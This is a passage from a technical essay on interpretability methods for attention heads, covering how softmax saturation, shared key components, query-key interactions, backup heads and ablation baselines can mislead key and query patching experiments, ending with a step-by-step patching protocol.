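Zheng and colleagues write that patching the answer positions was better for all of these rules, but for digits the averaged vector did slightly better. On the other rules, patching was better by 2 to 7 points, and some averaged vectors still scored clearly above chance. The claim that no task vector exists for such rules is therefore too strong, though the final position plainly carries less of the rule than it does for capitals.

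The reader heads in Qwen3-4B suggest a reason. They let the final position reach an answer without representing the whole rule. If LLaMA-7B works similarly, a vector from the end of one prompt contains the class or the answer for that prompt's string, so it is little use for another string. In contrast, the model already learned the relation "capital" in training, and one vector can specify it for any country. Most of Cheng and Zhang's tasks, such as upper case and antonyms, are also learned in training, so patching the final position should succeed on many of them.

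## What the attention formula hides from a patch

Even a patch at the right position can mislead, because keys and queries affect the head's output only through a dot product and a softmax. Either operation can hide the effect of a vector that matters or make an incidental change look important.

### A component that every key shares

Suppose a model tags every demonstration in an antonym prompt by adding the same vector $c$ to each demonstration's key. With the query fixed, all their scores rise by the same amount, $a = q \cdot c/\sqrt{d}$. As with any shift common to all the demonstrations, only their total share $T$ of the attention changes:

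$$\frac{T}{1-T} \;\to\; e^{a}\,\frac{T}{1-T}$$

If the demonstrations get 60% of a head's attention and the tag adds 2 to each of their scores, a patch that removes the tag from all their keys lowers their total attention to 17%. Each demonstration's share of that total stays the same, so someone who measures only relative attention among the demonstrations will conclude that the keys carry nothing about the task. A search over injection scales can also miss the tag if the rest of the head's attention goes to a sink with a short value vector.

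Adding the same vector $c$ to every key in the prompt, including the sink's, does not change the attention weights. *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (2023) proves this for the constant vector that some models add to all keys, and *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (Morrow, 2026) derives the same redundancy. *SageAttention* (2024), which speeds up attention by storing keys with fewer bits, reports that each key consists of a large component shared by all tokens and a small component specific to its own token. It subtracts the average key from every key before rounding, and this subtraction does not change the attention weights.

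Ding, Shi and Zhang (2026) explain in *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* that adding keys scales all the original attention weights by the same factor if the original queries and keys stay fixed. Within a layer, inserting another demonstration therefore can't change how a head divides its attention among the existing demonstrations.

Rotary encoding complicates this, because identical keys at different distances can get different scores, as *LLM Biases* (2026) shows. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) splits each score into a static part and a part that depends on distance. The static part dominates in heads that match content, so a shared tag should still have almost no effect on relative attention in those heads. In heads that follow position, removing the tag could change how attention is divided among the demonstrations, even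 though they all share the same tag.

A change in total attention isn't proof of a tag either, because noise can also change the total. *Quantized Keys Steal Attention* (2026) shows this for video generation, where rounding errors in stored keys increase those keys' total share even though the errors average to zero. This happens because attention exponentiates the scores, so raising a score adds more weight than lowering it by the same amount removes. If half of the demonstrations' scores rise by 1 and half fall by 1, their weights before normalization are multiplied by $(e + e^{-1})/2 = 1.54$ on average. If the demonstrations started with equal scores and half of the attention, they would now get 61% of it. A patch with random keys can therefore draw attention to the demonstrations without carrying any information about the task.

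### Why similar keys can behave differently

Researchers often compare keys by their cosine similarity or look for clusters among them. These comparisons depend on features of the keys that the softmax ignores. All three heads below give their two tokens attention weights of 0.88 and 0.12, again leaving out the scaling by $\sqrt{d}$:

| Query | Keys | Scores | Cosine similarity of the keys |
|---|---|---|---|
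| (1, 1) | (1, 1), (1, −1) | 2, 0 | 0 |
| (0.1, 1) | (10, 1), (10, −1) | 2, 0 | 0.98 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1), (0, −1) | 1, −1 | −1 |

The second head stretches one coordinate of the keys and shrinks the same coordinate of the query. The third subtracts the average key. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) conclude in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that lengths and angles measured at a query or key are not properties of the function the model computes. Rotary encoding allows fewer such changes of coordinates, but they find the conclusion still holds.

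This weakens one piece of evidence for the key view, the projection in which ambiguous and unambiguous keys form separate clusters once the demonstrations can attend to one another. The projection picks the directions in which the vectors vary most, and the queries may hardly respond to those directions. A safer distance between two keys is the average squared change in score when one replaces the other:

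$$D^2(k, k') = \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\frac{\big(q \cdot (k - k')\big)^2}{d}\right]$$

The average is over queries that the head forms in real prompts. $D$ stays the same if we change coordinates or add a constant to every key.

### Heads that barely respond

Consider a head that gives one token a score of 10 and another a score of 0:

| Change to the first token's match | Its score | Its attention weight |
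|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.99995 |
| Key halved | 5 | 0.993 |
| Query halved | 5 | 0.993 |
| Both halved | 2.5 | 0.924 |

Halving the query or the key alone lowers the attention weight by less than 0.01, which looks like a null result. Halving both lowers it by 0.076, nearly six times the sum of the separate effects. Each halving alone lowers the score by 5, but both together lower it by only 7.5, less than the sum of 10. The query and the key therefore seem to reinforce each other when one measures weights, but to overlap when one measures scores.

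How much a change in a score moves the attention weight depends on the slope of the softmax, which for two tokens is $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the weight on the first token. Lowering the first token's score by 1 moves its weight from 0.5 to 0.27 if the two scores start equal, but only from 0.99995 to 0.99988 if the first starts 10 higher. Halving the query halves every score in the head. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) proves that multiplying all scores by a positive factor only makes the attention sharper or flatter.

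A head that attends mostly to the sink is in a similar state. When no label repeats, one strong reader head in Qwen3-4B puts 91% of its attention on the sink, which gives it a slope of 0.08, a third of the maximum. A small improvement in a label's key would show up only weakly in that head.

A head's output can also stay the same when its weights do move. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, call this *attention self-repair*. In their example, three tokens have weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0. Removing either of the first two scores sends its weight to the other token, which has the same value, so the output remains 1. Only removing both changes it. For any measure $F$ of the answer, they derive

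$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial s_j} = \alpha_j \sum_k \alpha_k (g_j - g_k), \qquad g_k = \frac{\partial F}{\partial \alpha_k}$$

where $s_j$ is a score and $\alpha_j$ its weight. If the tokens that get attention all push the answer equally, the differences $g_j - g_k$ vanish, and so does the effect of a small change in any one score. They found self-repair in every input they tested, on average 65 to 1,200 times per input.

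Demonstrations of one task tend to supply similar values, so in a few-shot prompt a head can shift its attention among them without much change in the information it receives. Such a shift may be another reason why Bakalova and colleagues could replace the keys at the demonstrations' outputs with so little effect. Their result would then show that it doesn't matter which of those demonstrations the heads attend to, but not that the keys are unimportant for attending to demonstrations in the first place.

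### When the query and the key both change

The two-key head used earlier to compare single patches shows what can happen when an experimenter patches the query and the first key together. The table gives the weight on the first demonstration:

| | Original first key (1, 0) | Patched first key (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Original query (2, 0) | 0.881 | 0.5 |
| Patched query (0, 2) | 0.119 | 0.5 |

The query patch alone changes the weight by −0.762, and the key patch alone by −0.381. If these effects were additive, applying both patches would give a weight of −0.262, but attention weights cannot be negative. The actual weight is 0.5, because the key patch makes the two keys identical and every query then gives them equal weight.

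Dividing this joint effect by the Shapley rule gives a strange result:

$$\phi_Q = \tfrac12\big[(0.119 - 0.881) + (0.5 - 0.5)\big] = -0.381$$

$$\phi_K = \tfrac12\big[(0.5 - 0.881) + (0.5 - 0.119)\big] = 0$$

Patching the key removed the head's whole preference, but the key's average contribution is zero. Patching it lowers the attention weight by 0.381 under the original query and raises it by the same amount under the patched one. Splitting the combined contribution of queries and keys that Wang and colleagues report could also produce a zero of this kind.

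The interaction is already present in the score. If the patch changes the query by $\delta_q$ and the key by $\delta_k$, then

$$(q + \delta_q)\cdot(k + \delta_k) = q\cdot k + \delta_q\cdot k + q\cdot\delta_k + \delta_q\cdot\delta_k$$

For the first demonstration, the four terms are 2, −2, −2 and 4. Either patch alone removes the match and brings the score to 0, while both together restore it to 2. The last term appears only when both patches are applied, so single patches can't reveal it, however many are run.

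### Pairs that no prompt produces

The query at the final position and the keys it is compared with vary together because they depend on the same demonstrations. Training adjusts the head only on query-key pairs from the same prompt, so a patch that replaces one and keeps the other can create a pair outside the range the head was trained on.

Differences in vector length alone can cause problems for a patch. Suppose the relevant part of the query is 4 in the source prompt and 1 in the target prompt, while the relevant part of the key is 0.5 in the source and 2 in the target. A competing token has a score of 0.

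| Query from | Key from | Score | Weight on the demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Source | 4 × 0.5 = 2 | 0.88 |
| Target | Target | 1 × 2 = 2 | 0.88 |
| Source | Target | 4 × 2 = 8 | 0.9997 |
| Target | Source | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.62 |

The head attends equally to the demonstration in both real prompts, but patching the query concentrates its attention there, and patching the key makes it attend there somewhat less. Neither effect reflects how the head behaves on either real prompt.

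A mismatch in content can do the same. If a query and a key match partly because both reflect the language or format of their prompt, replacing only one of them breaks the match, even if this shared feature is unrelated to the rule. Key patching normally holds the query at its target value, so it creates mixed pairs in every patched layer.

This problem mostly affects patches that damage an answer or do nothing. When Sen Sharma and colleagues moved a query for fruit to a new list, the model usually picked the fruit there. A broken match between the query and the keys might have made the model fail, but is very unlikely to have made it choose the one item that meets the source prompt's criterion.

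### Gradients in place of patches

An exact test of every key and query takes a separate run of the model for each. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. The gradient is the rate at which the chosen measure $F$ changes as an activation $a$ moves slightly, and multiplying it by the full change gives the estimate:

$$\hat\Delta = (a^{\text{src}} - a^{\text{target}}) \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial a}$$

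Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, compared gradient-based estimates of patching effects with exact patches in Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters. Many of the important components that the estimates missed were keys and queries. When a head's attention is saturated, the gradient is nearly zero, even though a large enough patch would change the attention substantially.

Their repair recomputes the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only for what comes after it. For a query, it works like this:

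1. Save the query from the source run, and the keys and attention weights from the target run.
2. Combine the source's query with the target's keys and compute the new weights.
3. Multiply the change in each weight by the gradient with respect to that weight, and add up the products:

$$\hat\Delta_Q = \sum_i \big(\alpha_i^{\text{patched}} - \alpha_i\big)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial \alpha_i}$$

For a key, the sum also includes a term for every later token that attends to it. Estimating a key patch restricted to the final position would use only that position's term. With an efficient method for the keys, the whole correction takes less compute than two forward passes.

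Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, later found that this leaves out much of the error, most of which they attribute to the network after the patched component. Across three model families, the curvature of the whole network's response was 2 to 66 times that of the component itself, and the two were almost uncorrelated. They therefore add a second-order term, $\tfrac12\delta^\top H \delta$, where $\delta$ is the change in the activation and $H$ contains the second derivatives of $F$. They can also split the patch into several steps and correct each one. In Llama 3.1 8B, on a task of completing a sentence with the right name, the relative error for the five most important components was 19.8% with plain gradients, 8.4% with one second-order step and 3.5% with five. On factual recall, five steps reduced it only from 53.2% to 48.7%. A single step can also overshoot and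 increase the error, which rose from 22.3% to 47.5% in Pythia-410M.

Zhang and Wang tested whole heads and feed-forward components, however, and not separate queries and keys, which feed directly into a softmax. The saturated head above shows why that matters. Suppose a key patch lowers its score from 10 to 0:

| Method | Estimated change in attention weight |
|---|---|
| Exact patch | −0.500 |
| Gradient | −0.0005 |
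| Gradient and one second-order step | −0.003 |
| Five second-order steps | −0.451 |
| Softmax recomputed | −0.500 |

A single second-order step still misses almost the entire effect, because the softmax's slope and curvature are both close to zero at the starting point. Recomputing the softmax removes this error, and a second-order term could then correct for the later layers.

In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) patch a small sample of components exactly on a single prompt and shift all the unmeasured estimates by the sample's median error. They use their remaining exact measurements on the components with the largest estimates. This lowers the error by up to 26% compared with using all the exact measurements on the largest estimates, and it works in models of up to 32 billion parameters. It probably wouldn't correct the estimate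 for a saturated key, though. That estimate is near zero, so the key is unlikely to be measured exactly, and the estimate's error is far larger than the median shift.

Gradients also leave out the product $\delta_q \cdot \delta_k$ when one change reaches both the query and the key. In an example from Edin and colleagues, an input of 3 produces a query of 12 and a key of 15, so the score is 180. Setting the input to zero lowers the score by 180, but the gradient predicts a drop of 360 because it counts the full drop once through the query and again through the key. Edin and colleagues therefore halve the gradient. To counter self-repair, they also flatten the softmax during the backward pass, which approximates the effect of changing several scores at once. Their method did best on average in a benchmark for finding the important connections in a model. Zhang and Wang, however, scored it on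 the effects of single components and found it less accurate than plain gradients on 12 of 13 tasks. These results are compatible, because a method built to estimate joint changes should misjudge individual ones.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, recompute the softmax to find the signals from earlier components that make a head attend to a given token. They remove these signals until the attention falls below a threshold. A signal counts only if it raises that token's score relative to the competing tokens. An earlier version of the method used a linear substitute for attention. On the name-completion task in Gemma 2 2B, the earlier version traced an average of 688 components, and the new one traced 87. The new version also defines the signals more narrowly, so the softmax may account for only part of the reduction.

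### Measurements for each problem

To find a shared tag, an experimenter can exchange only the average of the demonstrations' keys:

$$k_i' = k_i + \big(\bar k^{\text{src}} - \bar k^{\text{target}}\big)$$

One patch shifts the target's demonstration keys so that their average matches the source's. If the shift is made after the rotary position encoding, every demonstration key gains the same vector, so the patch can change the total attention on the demonstrations but not how it is split among them. The complementary patch uses the source's keys, shifted to have the target's average. Comparing the margins after the two patches would show whether the shared part of the keys or the differences between them affect the answer. Raw attention scores need a common baseline before they can be compared across runs. *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention* (2026) subtracts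 each query's average score over all positions, which leaves the attention weights unchanged. Subtracting the average over the demonstrations alone would remove the shared part's contribution to their scores.

Averaging a key's scores over many queries helps to separate how much attention the key attracts in general from how well it matches a particular query. *Exploiting Biases in Attention for Transformers* (2026) gives each token a learned preference that is the same for all queries, and finds that this preference comes to approximate the token's average score, more closely in deeper layers. One could average the scores of "make → made" and "let → let" over final-position queries from many tasks. A gap that remains between the two averages would support the key view, in which the query is generic, while a gap that appears only with past-tense queries would point to the match between query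 and key.

Because attention can saturate, the experimenter should record scores as well as weights. The difference between two scores equals the logarithm of the ratio of their attention weights, so it keeps changing when the weights have stopped. Moving the key from the target's to the source's in several steps and recording the margin at each also helps, since a flat start followed by a steep fall indicates a saturated head. Where several demonstrations have similar values, the patch has to change their keys together, and the experimenter should record the head's output along with its attention.

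For interactions, let $F(a, b)$ be the margin with the query patched ($a = 1$) or not, and the keys patched ($b = 1$) or not. One can report the four results together with

$$I = F(1,1) - F(1,0) - F(0,1) + F(0,0)$$

which is zero when the effects add. In the two-key head, with the attention weight in place of the margin, it is 0.762, as large as the biggest single effect.

The joint patch also helps to detect unnatural query-key pairs. If changing the query or the keys alone breaks the answer and changing both restores it, the single patches mainly disrupted the match between query and keys. The experimenter can also check whether each new score falls within the range the head produces on unpatched prompts.

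Gradient estimates for keys and queries should use the recomputed softmax, followed by exact patches of the highest-ranked candidates. The exact patches identify components whose effects were overestimated, but miss those whose estimates were too low. To check for those, Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the remaining components and calculate an upper bound, at a chosen confidence level, on the effect of any one of them.

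## Controls, redundant heads and the choice of heads to patch

A key or query copied from another prompt can carry information about that prompt's words, format and answer as well as its task, and any of these can change the margin. An experimenter therefore has to repeat the patch with other source prompts, other heads and other directions before concluding that the vector holds the task.

### Source prompts that separate the task from everything else

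*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) describes a case where most of the usual evidence was misleading. Five heads in Qwen2.5-7B seemed to handle adding and subtracting clock times. Ablating them lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats, compared with at most 0.486 on other kinds of prompt. Restoring the leading head's normal output at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the ablation damage. Quirke then copied that head's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, which raised the log-probability of the source prompt's answer by 1.209 nats. The increase was 1.338 nats when the source prompt also asked for subtraction, so the patch had moved something that clock prompts have in common rather than addition itself.

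Each control source catches a different error:

| Source of the patched vector | Conclusion if the answer moves as much as in the main patch |
|---|---|
| The target prompt itself | The code changes something it should leave alone |
| Another prompt with the same task | The effect comes from wording or format |
| A prompt with another task but the same answer | The patch copies an answer |
| For a sentence swap, another sentence of the same class | The effect comes from the particular words |

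Another control keeps the rule and changes all the words, in which case the effect should survive. Wessel tested this with her three-word patterns by copying the outputs of the heads that infer the rule from prompts with ten examples into prompts with one. Some source prompts shared words with the target prompt and others shared none. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on the A, B, A rule reached 83% with both kinds of source prompt. Source prompts with no shared words produced only 69% of the effect of those with shared words in Gemma 2 2B and 52% in Qwen3-4B, so about half of the apparent rule transfer in Qwen depends on shared words.

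If patching works in both directions, its effect can't be explained by general damage to the model or a general push towards one answer. Wessel gave Gemma 2 2B prompts with no examples, only the first two words of a pattern, which could continue as either A, B, A or A, B, B. Patching sixteen heads from A, B, A prompts into these ambiguous prompts raised accuracy on A, B, A from 1% to 56%, and patching the same heads from A, B, B prompts into the same ambiguous prompts raised accuracy on A, B, B from 8% to 73%.

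Comparing the effects of adding and removing a signal can also reveal a ceiling. In Qwen3-8B, Gao and Gao added their repeat signal to prompts without repeated labels, and the margin rose by 1.11 nats at normal strength and 1.10 at double strength. Removing the signal from prompts with repeated labels lowered the margin by 1.07 nats at normal strength and 3.02 at double strength.

A null result needs a positive control, which is a patch that should work if the method works at all. None of the heads Quirke tested cleanly transferred a computation between prompts. To check the method, Quirke added a function vector to prompts that left the task open, and success rose from 27% to 80%. The same vector had no effect on prompts that explicitly asked for the opposite. So the check shows that the method can detect a task written into an open prompt, but not that it would detect one strong enough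 to override an instruction. The positive control for a null result from key patching should use the same kind of prompt and the same measure as the failed patch.

### Random heads and random directions

Changing many heads at once can disturb a model regardless of which heads are changed. Gao and Gao therefore compare every set of heads with a random set of the same size from the same layers. In Qwen3-4B, they find 24 *brake heads*, which write against the label the model saw most recently. Ablating these heads raised the margin by 1.39 nats, while ablating 24 random heads raised it by 0.22.

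When most heads do nothing on the task, the heads that a rival explanation would pick are a stricter control than random heads. Ablating the sixteen heads that detect repeated labels reduced the repeat signal from +18.3 to −0.3. Ablating sixteen random heads changed it by at most 0.7, but ablating the sixteen heads with the highest induction scores changed it by 4.2. A comparison with random heads alone would have missed the induction heads' smaller contribution.

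When the patch adds a vector to an activation, the control adds a random vector of the same length, to show how much of the effect comes from length. Gao and Gao first used a fixed length in their small trained model, several times larger than the natural difference between the two kinds of prompt. Random vectors of that length destroyed the margin too, so they then set the length from the measured difference.

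A random direction is an especially weak control for keys. In a head with 128 dimensions, on average only 1/128 of its squared length lies along any given query, so it will hardly change the attention score. The difference between two keys from the same task, rescaled to the same length, would be a fairer control because it lies along directions in which keys normally vary.

### Patches that succeed by construction

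Controls can't make a patch informative if it would succeed in any transformer. One such patch copies the label tokens' keys and values in every layer, which always reproduces a label exchange. The proof doesn't depend on the tokens being labels. If two prompts differed only in a comma, copying the comma's keys and values in every layer would carry over the whole difference between the two runs, even if the comma had nothing to do with the task. A reviewer pointed this out to Gao and Gao and confirmed it on transformers with random weights. A good general test is to run a planned patch on an untrained model. If the patch recovers 100% of the difference there, recovering 100% in the trained model is no evidence about what training produced.

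Some null results are just as empty, such as patching the demonstrations' keys from a prompt that differs only in its test input.

### When no single head matters

A patch on one head can also fail because many heads share the work. Gao and Gao ablated heads at the final position, one at a time and in groups:

| Heads ablated in Qwen3-4B | Change in margin (nats) |
|---|---|
| Single head with the largest loss | −0.14 |
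| Single reader head with the largest loss | −0.09 |
| Twenty reader heads | −0.74 |
| Twenty random heads from the same layers | +0.02 |

The contrast is sharper in Llama-3.2-3B. Of 288 heads in the upper layers, none changed the margin by more than 0.12 nats on its own, and 271 changed it by no more than 0.03. Yet ablating the 24 heads that ranked highest as brakes raised the margin by 1.90 nats on fresh prompts, and ablating the 20 that ranked highest as readers lowered it by 0.56. A search that patched one head at a time could easily have missed both groups.

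Gao and Gao attribute the large groups to the limited strength of each head. No head in Qwen3-4B adds more than 0.2 nats directly to the answer, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads. But this limit covers only direct contributions, and about two thirds of the readers' effect passes through later heads and feed-forward networks, which could amplify it.

If strength were the only problem, a few amplified readers should be able to replace the rest. Gao and Gao multiplied the outputs of three readers and measured the margin with two kinds of made-up label:

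| Intervention | Rare-word labels | Symbol labels |
|---|---|---|
| Three readers doubled | +0.40 | +0.25 |
| Three random heads doubled | +0.04 | +0.03 |
| Three readers multiplied by eight | −0.56 | −0.84 |
| The other seventeen readers ablated | −0.89 | −0.50 |
| Seventeen ablated, three multiplied by four | −0.46 | −0.44 |

The three readers recovered about half of the loss on rare words but little of the loss on symbols. Gao and Gao conclude that the other seventeen readers carry information that these three lack. Part of the shortfall may also come from strong amplification, which disrupts the model, as the multiplication by eight shows.

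Because the readers share the work, a key or query patch has to cover the whole group.

### Four heads that restore most of an answer

Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, found a much smaller group in Pythia-1B. All eight demonstrations in Liu's prompts have the label "cat", and the model then answers "cat" even when the test input describes a dog. Liu copied head outputs from prompts with correct labels into these prompts and measured how much of the lost probability of "dog" this restored. Copying the outputs of four of the model's 128 heads restored 87.6%.

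The best single head restored 16.7%, so four heads with separate, additive effects could restore at most 67%. Liu infers that the heads reinforce one another. The use of probabilities may be enough to explain this, because a push of a given size moves a low probability less than a middling one. When Liu patched whole layers, the average probability of "dog" was 0.048 before the patch and 0.443 in the control prompts. With these endpoints, we can convert the recoveries into log-odds:

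| Heads patched | Recovery in probability | Approximate recovery in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7% | 34% |
| 2 | 39.1% | 59% |
| 4 | 87.6% | 93% |
| 8 | 129.8% | 117% |

In log-odds, patching four heads restores less than three times as much as patching one, so there is no need to assume that the heads reinforce each other. The conversion to log-odds is rough because it uses average probabilities. Patching eight heads overshoots the control on both measures, so a recovery near 100% doesn't prove that an experimenter has found exactly the right heads.

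The contrast with Qwen is smaller than it looks, because Liu's 87.6% comes from restoring heads and Gao and Gao's 0.74 nats comes from removing them. When Liu zeroed the heads that contribute most directly to "cat", the model still answered "cat". Restoring a few heads was enough to correct the answer, but the error didn't depend on the zeroed heads. The comparable experiment in Qwen3-4B copies the outputs of twenty reader heads from a prompt with a changed demonstration, which reproduces 60% of the change on rare-word labels. Pythia-1B is also smaller, and its prompts are extremely biased towards one label. Both experiments copy whole head outputs, so neither shows whether the effect comes from keys, queries or values.

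### Heads that make up for a patch

Other heads can hide the importance of a patched head by compensating for it. The best-known example is the name-completion task in GPT-2 small, where three heads copy the right name to the final position. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that removing all three lowers the margin from 2.57 by only 0.28, because eight *backup heads* take over. Removing the three heads together with their backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

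A perfectly dormant backup looks exactly like an irrelevant head as long as the main heads work. Gong and colleagues prove that no score based only on tests of individual heads in the intact model can always tell them apart. Their method tests each candidate twice:

1. Ablate the candidate in the intact model and measure the change in the output.
2. Ablate the main heads, and take the resulting output as the new baseline.
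3. Ablate the candidate as well, and measure the change from that baseline.
4. Rank the candidates by how much their effect has grown.

This ranking placed a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best ranking from the intact model. The growth also depended on which heads they removed first. After they removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, a known backup ranked above another head only 40% of the time.

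Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that backups switch on at all. They studied true-or-false judgements in four models, where one or two neurons carry about half of the answer. They varied the signal in these neurons and measured the contribution $E$ of other units, mostly in later layers:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 in the normal run, 0 when the signal is removed and −1 when it is reversed. A unit with a negative $\gamma$ is a *counterweight*, which already works against the signal in the normal run. Removing the signal removes this opposition, which looks like repair. For example, a unit with an own contribution of 1 and a $\gamma$ of −1 contributes 0 in the normal run and 1 once the signal is removed, so it looks dormant in the normal run even though it is responding to the signal. Of 81 units that the signal could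 reach, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the signal.

Distinguishing a counterweight from a switch requires weakening the signal in steps, because a counterweight's contribution changes steadily, whereas a switch's stays flat and then jumps. Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines at three strengths, which predicted the results at the two strengths in between fairly well, with an $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. Many other smooth curves would probably pass this test too, but the result is evidence against an abrupt switch in these units.

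On either account, a near-zero effect from one head is weak evidence that the head is unimportant. Key and query patches have the same problem. A patch that sends a reader head's attention to the sink removes most of what that head normally copies, and later heads can compensate as they would after an ablation. Holding those later heads at their unpatched values shows how much they compensated.

### What to put in place of a removed head

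Every ablation replaces an activation with some reference value, and the choice of value can decide the result. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on true statements and 1 on false ones, so the neutral value is 2. Setting the neuron to 2 would remove the signal, but setting it to zero on a true statement moves it to the "false" side, twice as far from neutral as a real false statement would. This is $\lambda = -2$ on Ahmad and colleagues' scale.

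Zero is also a poor reference for keys. A key of zero gives a score of 0. If the head's other scores are around −3, the zeroed token gets about 20 times as much attention as each other token. An average key from prompts in the same format would be safer.

Gao and Gao ran into this problem when they tested whether their named heads are enough to produce the answer. They kept those heads at the final position and replaced the outputs of all the others there. These are the margins with rare-word labels, where the intact model has a margin of about 1.14:

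| Heads kept | Others replaced by averages over ordinary text | Others replaced by outputs from a matched prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Named heads | −0.79 | +0.67 |
| Random heads | −0.83 | +0.16 |
| None | −0.82 | +0.19 |

With averages over ordinary text, the test can't rank the sets of heads, because these averages are so far from the heads' usual outputs that later layers receive input unlike what they normally handle. With matched prompts, the named heads clearly do better than random ones. The named set grew from 67 to 79 heads between the two tests, but this can't explain why keeping no heads also gives a better margin with matched prompts. All other positions run normally in both tests, so the result concerns how the model reads the demonstrations, not how it builds their keys.

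Even a matched reference can leak the answer. Gao and Gao first took replacement outputs from the next prompt in their files. For made-up labels, this was often the same prompt with another pair of labels, so the heads that were meant to be removed still received evidence for the right mapping. On symbol labels, the named heads then appeared to beat the intact model by 0.49 nats. With a properly matched reference, they did worse than the intact model by 0.28 nats.

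### How the choice of heads favours an answer

The way an experimenter chooses heads builds part of the result into them:

| Heads | Selection criterion | What the criterion favours | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FV heads | Their output at the final position restores the answer | Heads that copy task-specific content | Heads that write at the demonstrations |
| Filter heads | Patching their queries transfers the request | Queries that contain the criterion | Heads whose keys change with the task |
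| Reader heads | They attend to labels of the matching class | Keys and queries that match by class | Heads that select by other properties |

High success rates in the filter heads show that some queries carry a criterion, but not that queries matter more than keys across the model. A fair comparison would train a separate mask on key patches, with the same prompts and number of heads. Similarly, Gao and Gao chose the sharpest readers for attending by class, so it is not very surprising that changing a demonstration's class acts through those heads' keys, although the selection didn't guarantee the effect on the answer.

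Selection can also turn noise into an apparent effect. Suppose none of Qwen3-4B's 1,152 heads mattered, and the experimenter measured each one with an independent error of about 0.02 nats. The twenty lowest estimates would average about −0.05 nats and add up to a loss of about 1 nat, even though the true loss was zero. On fresh prompts, the same heads would average about zero. The loss of 0.74 nats from twenty readers was measured on fresh prompts.

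What fresh prompts test depends on how much they differ from the original ones. Liu used cross-validation, and the selected layers recovered at least 95% of the gap in every held-out group. But those groups contained the same eight demonstrations in new orders, so the test covers new orderings but not new examples. Gao and Gao drew new prompts from the same pools of sentences. When they later used meaningful label words such as "animal" and "food", they had to add 110 heads to the named set in Qwen3-4B, most of which barely matter with made-up labels. Which heads are important therefore depends on the kind of prompt used to find them.

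### Patching only part of a key or query

Replacing a few dimensions may give a more precise answer than replacing a whole vector, but it can activate a route that the model doesn't normally use. Suppose the source key is (2, 0), the target key is (0, 0) and the query is (0, 1). The keys differ only in the first coordinate, where the query is 0, so replacing the whole key leaves the score at 0. If the experimenter replaces only the part along the diagonal direction (1, 1), the patched key becomes (1, 1) and the score rises to 1. This happens because the diagonal combines the first coordinate with the second, which affects the score but is the same in both prompts.

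*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* found this in GPT-2 small. It trained one direction in a feed-forward layer and another in the residual stream to carry the order of two names, which later heads use in their queries. The table gives the share of the logit difference that each patch removed:

| Part patched | Feed-forward layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
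| Trained direction, without what the next step ignores | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The next step is the output matrix for the feed-forward layer, and the query matrices of three name-copying heads for the residual stream. The residual-stream direction passes both checks. Patching the feed-forward direction seems to work, but patching the whole layer has the opposite effect.

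Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the term "illusion" and show that removing the part of a direction that the output weights ignore is an unreliable test. In a toy network from the original paper, an input $x$ becomes the hidden vector $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second coordinate plus the third. Everyone agrees that the third coordinate carries the signal. Patching it from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 changes the output to 5, as it should. If the ignored part is removed first, the output is only 1.8, so the right direction fails the test. They add that patching the feed-forward directions changed at most 4.2% of the model's answers, which they regard as finding nothing.

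I think the reply succeeds against that test but leaves the −8% unexplained. Two parts of the layer could have strong effects that cancel, which *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* accepts as possible but unlikely. Anyone who patches part of a key should therefore also report the effect of patching the whole key. If only the partial patch has an effect, the claim needs further evidence, such as a natural prompt that changes the same part.

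Patches that don't use trained directions can have the same problem. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of patch often produce activations outside the model's natural range. Its synthetic examples show that such activations can trigger hidden pathways and still give the answer the experimenter expected. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) tests ways to detect these cases. It adds pathways that have no effect on its ordinary prompts, so that the misleading patches are known in advance.

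### A protocol

1. Build source and target prompts whose tasks predict different answers. Check on an untrained model that the patch doesn't succeed by construction.
2. Choose heads separately by key patches and by query patches, with equal numbers of heads and key-value groups, and test both sets on fresh prompts.
3. In each set, patch the keys alone, the query alone and both together, leaving the values fixed. Do this in both directions, and record scores, attention weights and the margin.
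4. Repeat the patches with the target itself as the source, with another prompt for the same task, with a different task that has the same answer, and with the same rule in other words.
5. Repeat them in random heads from the same layers and in heads that a rival explanation would choose. If the patch adds a direction, compare it with others of equal length.
6. If a patch has no effect, run a positive control, patch larger groups of heads, and hold later heads at their unpatched values.
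7. If the patch replaces only part of a vector, report the effect of replacing all of it.
8. Attribute the task to the keys or the query only if patching that side alone makes the model perform the source's task on new inputs, and the controls do not.
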